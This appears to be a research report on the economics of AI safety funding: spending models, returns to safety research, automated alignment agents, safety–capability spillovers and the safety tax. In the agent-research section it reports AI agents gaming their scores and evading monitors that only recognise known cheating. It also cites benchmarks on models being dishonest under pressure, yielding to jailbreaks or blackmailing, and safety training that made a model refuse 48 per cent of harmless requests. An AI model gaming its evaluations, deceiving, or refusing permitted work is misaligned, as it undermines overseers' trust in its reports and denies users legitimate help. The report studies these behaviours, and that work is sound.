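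In the interview with Gilson, Jones replies that nobody has to believe the probability is 90 per cent before acting, and that 1 per cent is enough. The units error undermines the claim that 1 per cent is enough. A better reply is that uncertainty is no reason to pick the lowest estimate. Someone who finds 0.38 per cent and 10 per cent equally believable faces an average risk of about 5.2 per cent, and should spend more than 8 per cent of GDP. This calculation correctly averages the risks before working out the spending. Jones instead finds the best spending for each simulated run, as if the person already knew how large the risk was, and then averages the spending figures.

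*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects instead that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without considering its incentives to help or harm them. If it had good reasons to cooperate, the chance of extinction could be well below the chance of building a misaligned system. That is a reason to use a lower extinction risk, but it doesn't determine how much lower.

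The assumption about effectiveness has even less evidence behind it. Nobody has ever spent a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, on AI safety, so nobody knows whether doing so would remove half of the removable risk. Jones's formula also uses this assumption about trillions of dollars to calculate what the first few billion would achieve. According to the formula, a programme costing 1 per cent of GDP would remove only 0.7 per cent of the removable risk. If the programme funded the most promising experiments first and removed a tenth of the removable risk, it would be worth about six times its cost, even if the total risk were 1 per cent.

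The zeros in the table depend on how productive the first dollars of safety spending are assumed to be, so they don't show that today's safety budgets are wasted. Jones's shortcut, in which 1 per cent more spending always lowers the risk by 0.01 per cent, makes those dollars much more productive than his full model does. With its units corrected, the shortcut gives spending of 0.18 per cent of GDP a year instead of zero. Choosing between these assumptions takes evidence about what safety research has achieved for its cost.

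### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI whatever anyone spends on safety. Growiec and Prettner first ask whether a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would develop it at all. They have in mind AI that could do all economically valuable work better than people. If humans keep making the important decisions, the economy grows by 1.75 per cent a year. If AI takes over those decisions, growth might reach 30 per cent a year, but with probability p everybody dies immediately. The planner is indifferent when

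welfare without the takeover = (1 − p) × welfare with it, if all goes well

In the baseline, p, the largest one-off risk the planner would accept, is 0.28 per cent. If the hazard instead kept rising as people consumed more, the planner would never accept it.

The result depends heavily on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. Growiec and Prettner set it at 1.5, in line with most studies of individuals. At that level utility has an upper limit, so even unlimited wealth can't make up for much risk of death. With risk aversion of 1 there is no limit, and the planner would accept a 45 per cent chance of extinction.

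The 0.28 per cent limit also depends on how much the planner values life. The published tables imply that the baseline values a life at about 14,000 years of present consumption, or roughly $800 million, some 80 times the US government's figure. With Jones's value of 180 years of consumption and everything else unchanged, the planner would accept a risk of about 18 per cent. Realistic risk aversion alone therefore doesn't produce a limit as strict as 0.28 per cent. Several of the researchers whose estimates Growiec and Prettner collected put the risk above 18 per cent, so they would still reject the gamble.

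Growiec and Prettner then suppose that nobody can stop AI development, and ask how much consumption the planner would give up to make it safe. They set risk aversion to 1 because at higher levels the planner would give up almost everything. The planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction, and about 25 per cent to remove a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 per cent chance of extinction 50 years later.

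These payments are less painful than they sound, because they come out of incomes that grow by 30 per cent a year. Someone whose consumption fell to an eighth of today's level would return to today's level in about seven years. The figures also give the value of removing the risk completely, without an estimate of whether research could do that. They are the most that safety could be worth to the planner, so they can't by themselves show how large a research budget should be. Growiec and Prettner may be right to call present underinvestment "colossal", but that conclusion also needs evidence that more money would lower the risk.

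A critic could object that these calculations undercount the value of faster progress. Growiec and Prettner include higher consumption but leave longer lives out of their main results. In an earlier paper, from 2024, Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces ordinary mortality. Growiec and Prettner reply that AI might also increase other dangers, for example by designing deadly pathogens, and that the extinction risks it could remove are small compared with those it creates. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because ordinary disease will kill most people now alive even though it poses almost no risk of extinction, and those people would gain a great deal from cures.

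*‘The AI Dilemma’* offers a stronger reply. It extends Jones's 2024 model by allowing the economy to grow without advanced AI. People then give up less by refusing the gamble, so the case for accepting a high risk is weaker. It also allows for a pause to work on safety. If the pause succeeded, people would get the cures late, which is bad for those who die in the meantime but much better than never getting them.

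Faster progress also makes survival worth more, since people have more to lose if AI is about to make their lives longer and richer. The prospect of faster progress is therefore an argument against delaying AI, but not against safety spending that causes no delay. A government that funds safety research from taxes may hardly slow AI down, but a lab that takes chips from its capability researchers has to weigh the lost progress against the reduction in risk.

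### From a share of GDP to a share of AI research

Jones's minimum of 1 per cent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson. To express that as a share of AI research, we need to know how much companies spend on AI R&D. The official American figure for 2022, in NCSES's *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, is $37 billion, but it is far out of date.

Compute spending gives a rough estimate of current research spending at two of the largest labs. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Epoch AI reports elsewhere that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Not all of that compute is for research, and research also needs staff. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1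 billion on R&D compute, $2.7 billion on inference and $2.9 billion on staff. If all the staff worked on R&D, Anthropic spent about as much on R&D, including staff, as it did on compute for all purposes.

At that ratio, the two labs together spend about $90 billion a year on R&D. The true figure is probably lower, because some staff work in sales or administration. Anthropic's $40 billion share of the estimate is at least plausible, since *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports total operating expenses of $17.5 billion for that quarter, a rate of $70 billion a year.

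If a government added $310 billion of safety research to the two labs' current $90 billion of R&D, safety's share would be 310 out of 400, or about 78 per cent. For simplicity, this counts all of the labs' R&D as capability research. If AI R&D worldwide is three times what the two labs spend, the share would still be 53 per cent. The corrected shortcut, 0.18 per cent of GDP, gives about $56 billion a year, which would be 38 per cent of the total when added to the two labs' R&D.

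The labs couldn't reach $310 billion by reallocating their R&D budget, which is less than a third of that. The sum is also nearly a third of US R&D spending in all fields, which NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* estimates at $993 billion for 2024. Safety research could hardly absorb so much money soon, but some of Jones's spending could go to other things, such as defences against engineered viruses. By comparison, the third of AI R&D that Bengio and colleagues ask for would be about $30 billion at these two labs, or 0.1 per cent of American GDP.

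Jones's calculation gives a dollar amount, which depends on the size of the risk, the value of the lives at stake and what the money achieves. It doesn't depend on how much the labs spend on capabilities, unless that spending changes the risk. If the two labs' R&D spending quadrupled in a year, as Anthropic's compute spending has been doing, the same $310 billion would make up 46 per cent of the new total instead of 78.

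A lab dividing its budget has to choose what proportion goes to safety, and it can raise that proportion just by cutting capability research. Doing so might make the world safer by slowing AI down, but it would not reduce risk in Jones's model, because the lab would be spending no more on safety than before.

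## Estimating what extra safety research buys

Jones had to assume how much another dollar of safety research would lower the risk. If his units are corrected and the risk is 1 per cent, the best budget is zero under one of his assumptions and about $56 billion a year under another. To choose between these assumptions, a funder needs a returns curve, which relates the research effort in a field to its results. Economists have estimated such curves for computer chips, crops and medicine. Nobody has measured one for safety research, though a few recent experiments provide hints about parts of the curve.

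### Why each result costs more than the last

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. In its best-known case, computer chips, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. There were 21 or 22 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so each one took roughly 14 per cent more researchers than the one before.

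The general formula, with an allowance for duplicated work, is

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.75, for example, twice as many researchers produce only 1.68 times as many new ideas. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the technology improves. In the working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues (2017) estimate β at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole American economy. Improving chips therefore makes new ideas harder to find by much less than the same improvement would in the whole economy. Chip research needed 18 times as many researchers only because the number of transistors rose about three-million-fold.

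Duplication matters most when a budget rises suddenly. If a funder doubles the number of safety researchers in one year, many of the newcomers will start on the same few problems. Slower growth gives new researchers time to spread out, but the remaining problems still get harder.

Returns to research can also rise while a field is young. In cancer research, the years of life saved per published clinical trial rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years per 100,000 people to just over one by 2006. Returns to safety research could still be rising, in which case its past results would understate what the next few years of funding could buy.

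### The logarithmic rule of thumb

When nobody has measured how research results grow with effort, a common guess is that they grow with its logarithm, so every doubling adds the same amount. Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect this in fields with many separate problems. Suppose a field has 20 problems that take about one researcher-year each, 20 that take ten and 20 that take a hundred, and that hard problems are worth the same on average as easy ones. Solving the three groups takes 20, 200 and 2,000 researcher-years, but each group brings the same benefit.

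The rule doesn't require researchers to know which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt gets a similar curve if researchers always choose the problems that offer the best value for money, and one that flattens a little more slowly if they work on everything at once. But the rule can fail near the beginning or end of a field, or where one discovery is worth far more than the rest. A vaccine programme with $2 million is hardly closer to protecting the world than one with $1 million, because neither could pay for trials and distribution.

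A square-root curve implies higher returns from large budgets. The table below compares the two curves, assuming that a field has produced 100 results so far and that both give the same marginal return today.

| Total effort, compared with today | Results, square root | Results, logarithmic | Marginal return, square root | Marginal return, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
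| 2× | 141 | 135 | 71% | 50% |
| 4× | 200 | 169 | 50% | 25% |
| 8× | 283 | 204 | 35% | 13% |

The choice of curve hardly matters for a single doubling of safety effort, which would raise results by 41 per cent on the square-root curve and 35 per cent on the logarithmic one. It matters more for the largest proposals. Raising safety's share of a fixed research budget from 6 per cent to a third would multiply safety effort by about 5.6. Results would then rise by 136 per cent on the square-root curve and 86 per cent on the logarithmic one.

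These figures are for total effort, including past work, so doubling an annual budget has less effect at first than doubling the total. If a field has spent $4 billion so far and spends $1 billion a year, doubling the budget raises next year's total from $5 billion to $6 billion. On a logarithmic curve, that adds about a quarter of what doubling the total would.

Jones's shortcut assumes that 1 per cent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 per cent. The risk then falls almost logarithmically with spending, and each doubling removes about 0.7 per cent of what remains. If the risk is 1 per cent, a doubling lowers it by about 0.007 percentage points, or 1 in 14,000, which is worth roughly $235 billion to Americans at the government's value per life. Doubling spending is therefore well worth it at a cost of $10 billion, but not at $1 trillion.

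### What the field can absorb

Both curves measure effort, and it takes time to turn money into effort. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a lack of human researchers is holding back alignment, and that they have far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. If so, the field has enough ideas that its returns would stay high if it could find the people.

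Training those people takes mentors. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. About 600 applicants for its empirical projects reached the third stage of selection for summer 2026. To double its intake without giving each mentor more fellows, MATS would need about 100 more mentors. If a tenth of its fellows eventually became mentors, producing that many would take more than eight cohorts. A large grant could speed this up by paying experienced researchers to supervise instead of doing their own work, but the field would lose some of that work.

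Access to models also limits what extra funding can buy. Anyone can download a small open model and try to make it more honest, but only a lab can let outsiders work on an unfinished version of its best model, and it may refuse whatever they offer to pay. A foundation that funds independent groups may therefore end up paying for many experiments on weak models and few on the models that worry it most.

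Compute is easier to buy than labour, but its value depends on how much labour there is to use it. The formula Tadepalli uses for capability research implies that if labour rose tenfold, another unit of compute would add about 3.5 times as much to research output as before. The same would hold for safety research if AI agents could supply the labour.

### AI agents as safety researchers

AI agents can already do safety research on some problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of AI agents ten faults to reduce in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

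Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the score and tried again. The score was how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed, as a proportion. Methods that clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions were disqualified. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

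Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans closed 20 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

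Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans never saw how their ideas scored and couldn't revise them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. The comparison mainly shows that a lot of trial and error beats one good guess. A separate test gives better evidence of the value of human ideas. They started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well.

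At $4 an hour per agent, a five-agent team costs at most $960 for 48 hours, excluding the training chip. At $150 an hour, a human researcher could cost $1,200 per idea. Training for 150 attempts takes about 75 hours on one chip, so a lab could run the same search on hundreds of faults without using much of its safety compute.

Safety research on larger models would use far more compute. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and got the model to an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. They warn that some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempt would need a long and expensive run. In that case, safety researchers could use much more compute but would learn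 less from each unit of it.

The agents duplicated work too. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used the same basic approach. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading each other's results, the agents closed 17 per cent of the gap instead of 23. The researchers tried this only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that sharing results makes a larger team more productive.

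Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an earlier experiment that came closer to tracing a returns curve. Nine agents worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. After 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, they had closed 97 per cent of the gap to a model trained on correct answers. Another $18,000 could have closed at most the remaining 3 per cent. Agents can quickly use up the room for improvement on a single problem with a fixed score, so spending more on them is useful only if somebody keeps finding new problems worth solving.

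### Choosing the problems

AI models are worse than human researchers at judging which safety research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals and experienced safety researchers score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues used these scores to build a test of 92 pairs of proposals in which one was clearly better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' favourite 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for a human researcher. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

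With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points. Fable 5 is probably worse than the researchers and may be little better than chance. It got 69 per cent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, which would mean it was especially bad at choosing between two proposals that answered the same question.

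Skill at other tasks didn't seem to help. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol both scored near chance, though they were among the best models on general tests of how well agents carry out tasks.

The test measures agreement, though, and the researchers may be wrong. Their estimated agreement was only 53 per cent before they talked to each other. It reached 77 per cent afterwards, but only because Baig and colleagues kept the pairs with confident ratings and a wide gap in scores. A commenter on *TASTE* doubts that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A funder should conclude that picking good safety projects is hard for everyone, and that models can't yet do it for them.

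Models do much better once somebody has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts the same AI research problems and compared their experiment designs. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute as the best expert to reach the same score. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports a similar split in political science, with the newest models designing better studies than those a leading scholar has published but mostly failing to pick better questions.

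The split is less clear in *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which compared models' proposals with what researchers published the following year. The models roughly matched the researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, this test rewards predicting what people will do next, so a good proposal that nobody pursued would score badly.

Faster experiments can speed up safety research only so much if people still have to choose the problems and check the results. Suppose a safety team spends 60 per cent of its time on well-defined experiments and 40 per cent on choosing problems and checking results. If agents made the experiments ten times as fast, the team would finish its work in 46 per cent of the time, or about 2.2 times as fast. Even with instant experiments, it would work only 2.5 times as fast. To go faster than that, the team would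 have to hire people with good judgement or find better ways to check results.

Checking may be the harder of these. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry that automated research on hard-to-judge questions will contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A lab could then be wrongly confident that its next model is safe, and more research would have made matters worse. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a small example: a researcher who knew the task well missed that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 per cent of their agents' attempts, but a monitor can catch only the kinds of cheating it recognises.

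### Neglect and difficulty

Many people who want more safety funding argue that the field is small, so newcomers can still take the easiest unsolved problems. If progress grows with the logarithm of effort, the marginal return is inversely proportional to the effort already spent. Suppose capability research has had 16 times as much effort as safety research, and doubling the effort would solve the same fraction of the problems in each. The next safety researcher would then solve 16 times as large a fraction of their field's problems as the next capability researcher would.

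A common objection to favouring neglected fields is that a field may be small because it is difficult. Good researchers look for problems they can solve, and may have avoided safety because they didn't know where to start. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* offers a partial answer. It defines tractability as the fraction of a problem we would expect to solve by doubling the resources, and takes 10 per cent as a typical value. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to make the progress expected from one doubling on a typical problem. Few solvable problems are much harder than that, so a problem with thousands of times less funding than another is probably the better choice even if it is harder.

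Safety research isn't very neglected. A sixteenfold gap in effort is much smaller than a hundredfold range in difficulty, so we can't conclude from the gap alone that safety has the higher marginal return. The argument from neglect is stronger for topics within safety that almost nobody has studied.

The agent experiments also suggest that some safety problems are harder than others. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that many people had already studied, and a cheap search still found large improvements in small models. Progress on those faults seems to have been limited by how many methods people had time to try. There is no comparable evidence for faults that nobody knows how to score, such as a model that behaves well only until it has a chance to cause serious harm. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) gives another example, which is whether a safety technique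 will keep working on smarter models. Researchers may have neglected these problems because they are hard to score.

### Measuring the curve

Nobody has measured the returns curve for safety research, so any numerical estimate of the effect of doubling a safety budget relies on an assumed curve. Gan, for example, has to assume how quickly a lab learns from extra safety compute.

A lab could measure part of the curve cheaply by giving teams of agents the same set of faults with one, two, four, eight and sixteen times a basic budget, repeating each run several times, and scoring the results on tests the agents had never seen. The range has to be wide because the square-root and logarithmic curves are too close to tell apart at twice the budget. The lab should also include some faults that the agents can't score for themselves, and have human experts judge those results without knowing the budget.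 If returns fell much faster on those faults, the lab would know that compute can't easily replace judgement.

Measuring returns to human research is harder because funders give more money to projects they expect to succeed, so larger projects would tend to have better results even if the extra money achieved nothing. Funders could avoid this problem by holding a lottery among proposals that reviewers rate about equally, with some winners getting twice the usual grant. They would have to follow every project for several years, including the failures, and record staff time and compute as well as money. Economists have studied medical research using differences in NIH grants that had little to do with project quality. Safety funders make far fewer grants, so they would probably have to pool their records to do the same.

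All of this would measure results such as faults fixed or questions settled. Judging how much those results lower the chance of catastrophe would be a separate step, and it would be more credible if experts did it before the research began. They could estimate how much solving each problem would reduce the risk, and a funder could later compare those estimates with what the solutions did for real models.

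## Accounting for spillovers between safety and capability research

So far, this report has valued safety projects only by their safety results. But much safety research also makes models more capable, and some capability research makes them safer. A funder who ignores these spillovers will misjudge how much an additional researcher or block of chips changes the hazard.

### Three relations

Safety work can advance capabilities. If a team trains a model to check its own reasoning to avoid harmful mistakes, the model will probably get better at maths too.

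Capability work can also advance safety. A model that knows more medicine gives safer medical advice, even if its developers only wanted a higher score on a medical exam.

When capability research complements safety research, the benefit grows with the amount of safety research and is zero if nobody does any. For example, a better coding model lets a safety researcher run more experiments in a day, but it prevents no harm by itself.

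### The net effect on the hazard

Suppose a project adds *a* units of safety progress and *b* units of capability progress. Let *r* be the amount by which a unit of safety progress reduces the hazard, and *i* the amount by which a unit of capability progress increases it. Then

change in hazard = (b × i) − (a × r)

The project lowers the hazard only if a × r is greater than b × i, or equivalently, if b/a is less than r/i.

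For example, if a unit of safety progress lowers the yearly hazard by 0.010 percentage points and a unit of capability progress raises it by 0.002, a project that adds five units of capability for every unit of safety leaves the hazard unchanged. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Project | Safety added (a) | Capability added (b) | Change in yearly hazard, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
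| Safety project, small spillover | 1 | 1 | −0.008 |
| Safety project, medium spillover | 1 | 3 | −0.004 |
| Safety project, large spillover | 1 | 6 | +0.002 |
| Capability project, some benefit to safety | 0.5 | 10 | +0.015 |

Both *a* and *b* should include only progress that would not have happened anyway. If another team would have found the same method a year later, only the one-year speedup counts. The test leaves out the benefits of capability progress, such as cures and higher incomes, so someone who values those highly might accept a project that fails it.

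### Training on human feedback

The best-known case is training on human feedback, which began as alignment work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team applied it to GPT-3, then the company's large language model. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers. The team trained a second model to predict the rankings, used its scores to train GPT-3, and called the result InstructGPT.

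The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The final training runs for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-3. On tasks that called for answers based only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It gave about 25 per cent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic. The training mainly made the model better at doing what people asked, which helps safety only if they ask for something harmless.

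Developers now use the method routinely. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes it as an ordinary stage in turning a model that only continues text into an assistant.

Paul Christiano, who had worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) since 2017 and co-authored the InstructGPT paper, later defended the method in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argues that researchers need a basic solution before they can study where it fails. He also thinks that imitating good examples works nearly as well, and that someone else would soon have developed RLHF anyway. His "wild guess" is that his work from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

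Critics replied that this leaves out ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022 and which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. One of them, Oliver Habryka, credited most of its success to human feedback and thought it had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. He estimated total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes that an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted the percentage and guessed that it would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka thought this money would speed up AI three to five times as much as the same amount of average AI investment. If the effect grows in proportion, powerful AI would arrive three to ten weeks sooner.

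They also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success came from human feedback. Christiano put more weight on the free, convenient chat interface and on how little the public knew about what such models could already do. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he called economically unviable and which seemed to have had only simpler training. The comparison is suggestive, but nobody outside the companies knew exactly how they had trained either system.

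Another critic argued that the work made no difference if others would have done it anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that one has to weigh a harm against the benefits. He is right on both points, but the claim that others would have done the work shrinks *a* as well as *b*, so he can't apply it only to *b*.

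It may help to measure both the harm and the benefit to safety in time. If the work brought dangerous AI two weeks closer, safety researchers lost two weeks, and the work was worthwhile if it advanced their field by more than that. However, the lost weeks come just before dangerous AI arrives, when the field is larger. If it is then ten times as large as it was in 2020, losing two weeks means losing as much effort as the 2020 field made in 20 weeks, and losing ten weeks means losing almost two years' worth. Ouyang and colleagues note that several proposals for aligning more advanced systems build on human feedback. That contribution could easily be worth 20 weeks of the 2020 field's effort. It is much less clear that it is worth two years, and nobody in the dispute estimated the safety benefit in numbers.

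ChatGPT may also have drawn people into safety research. If it caused part of the jump in safety papers between 2023 and 2024, that part should count as an offsetting benefit to safety.

### Does safety improve as models get more capable?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capability. It calculated a single capability score for each of 26 chat models from 12 capability benchmarks, using the combination of benchmark scores that varied most across the models (the first principal component). This score captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the capability benchmark scores.

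They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, always counting a higher result as safer. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks was 0.68. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as low.

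| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used to study how people can supervise stronger models | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −0.31 |
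| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely followed capability. A lab could therefore train a larger model, report better scores on these benchmarks and present this as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The correlation also depends on the scoring method. The Brier score, which measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. Root-mean-square calibration error, another calibration measure, had a correlation of only 0.20 because it leaves out the part of the Brier score that rewards correct answers.

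These correlations compare finished models, so they give some evidence of spillovers from capability to safety but don't show how much safety research advances capabilities. A high correlation could mean that safety improves as models get better, or that the benchmark is just another capability test. In both cases, Ren and colleagues recommend working on problems that larger models won't solve. The strong negative correlation for weapons knowledge is almost true by definition, since a model that knows more biology also knows more dangerous biology.

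Later studies have mostly examined model behavior and found weaker links. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models will contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Models trained with more compute were more accurate but tended to be less honest, with a correlation of −0.60 between compute and honesty. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models use dangerous capabilities, safety correlated at only about 0.10 with general capability.

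Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) followed up the idea in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, using models from 2024 and 2025. Scores on two knowledge tests correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks. Their correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models but only −0.16 across 40. Their correlation with resisting jailbreaks was 0.08 in the smaller group and 0.34 in the larger one. These changes could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also saw an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks among seven models, but it disappeared when they compared 18. It would be unwise to base a budget on any one of these correlations.

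Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores could differ a lot in safety depending on which organisation made them. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), safety scores ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and DeepSeek's reasoning model scored slightly lower than its counterpart without reasoning training. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared ten models in ten languages. Attacks succeeded less often where a model knew the language better, but this correlation disappeared once the analysis controlled for each model's and each language's average. Capability research thus seems to improve accuracy and moral knowledge a good deal without separate safety work, but not honesty under pressure or resistance to misuse.

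### What safety measures cost in performance

Some safety measures make a model less capable, or more expensive to run. Researchers call the lost performance a safety tax or alignment tax. For example, InstructGPT's training made it worse at some reading and translation tasks, though Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger loss in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Before safety training, the model gave harmful answers to 60.4 per cent of harmful questions. Training on 1,000 examples of brief refusals cut this to 0.8 per cent, but the model's average accuracy on maths and science problems fell from 63.4 to 32.5 per cent. Training on examples with longer reasoning lowered accuracy by only 7 percentage points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8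 per cent of the harmful questions.

A survey from the same year, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), concluded that better methods reduce the safety tax but still leave a slight loss. Much of that loss may come from the safety examples used in training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes it to examples written by another model or a person, because these differ from the way the model itself reasons. Rewriting the examples to suit the model raised average reasoning accuracy by 30 per cent on one set of examples and 21 per cent on another, compared with ordinary training.

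*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) changes the training itself. Each training step moves the model's parameters in some direction. If a step that would improve safety partly opposes the direction that improves reasoning, *SAVeR²* removes the opposing part. Otherwise, it leaves the step unchanged. With this and other changes, the average safety score of a model with 7 billion parameters rose from 44 to 93, while its average on general tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8. A model twice as large improved slightly on the general tests.

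Safety training left the smaller model's ability to reason intact, but customers don't benefit from that ability when the model refuses their harmless requests. In tests that include many harmless requests that look harmful, the model refused 48 per cent of harmless requests, up from 5 per cent before safety training. When Sun and colleagues added harmless requests to the training, refusals fell to 22 per cent, but the average score on two of the safety tests also fell, from 99 to 96.

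Filters around a model also add less to compute costs than they used to. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes programs that screen conversations for attempts to get dangerous information. The first version added 23.7 per cent to compute costs and raised refusals of harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points. The new version adds about 1 per cent and refuses 0.05 per cent of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* attributes the saving partly to a first check that uses little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second check that uses more.

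Research that makes an existing safeguard cheaper may lower the hazard more than research on a new one, because labs will use a cheap safeguard more widely. If a fifth of labs use a filter, making it cheap enough that four-fifths use it prevents four times as much harm. A cheaper safeguard also frees compute that labs can use for capabilities, so *b* should include this saving.

### Can safety research do harm?

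A project can fail the net-effect test by speeding up capabilities, but some critics worry more that labs will release a model that only looks safe. For example, a household robot that sometimes injures children won't sell. If researchers prevent the obvious accidents but leave a rarer and much worse fault, the robot may reach the market while it is still dangerous.

Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if a lab releases it. The lab can see that the model is unreliable, so there is only a 10 per cent chance that it releases the model, and the overall risk is 1 per cent. Safety researchers then fix the visible faults, which reduces the chance that a release causes a catastrophe to 6 per cent. The lab is now confident in the model and releases it. The model is safer than before, but the overall risk has risen to 6 per cent.

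This argument is strongest if failures come suddenly, with models behaving well until they become able to cause a disaster. If failures instead get worse gradually, each repair reduces the harm, and the lab can learn from the accidents that remain. The argument also depends on the lab's willingness to wait. If competition had made release 90 per cent likely from the start, the research would have lowered the overall risk from 9 to 6 per cent. In this example, the research reduces the overall risk if the chance of release without it is above 60 per cent. Labs already release new models often, so the worry probably applies less to ordinary releases than to unusual steps, such as letting AI systems run a lab's research with little supervision.

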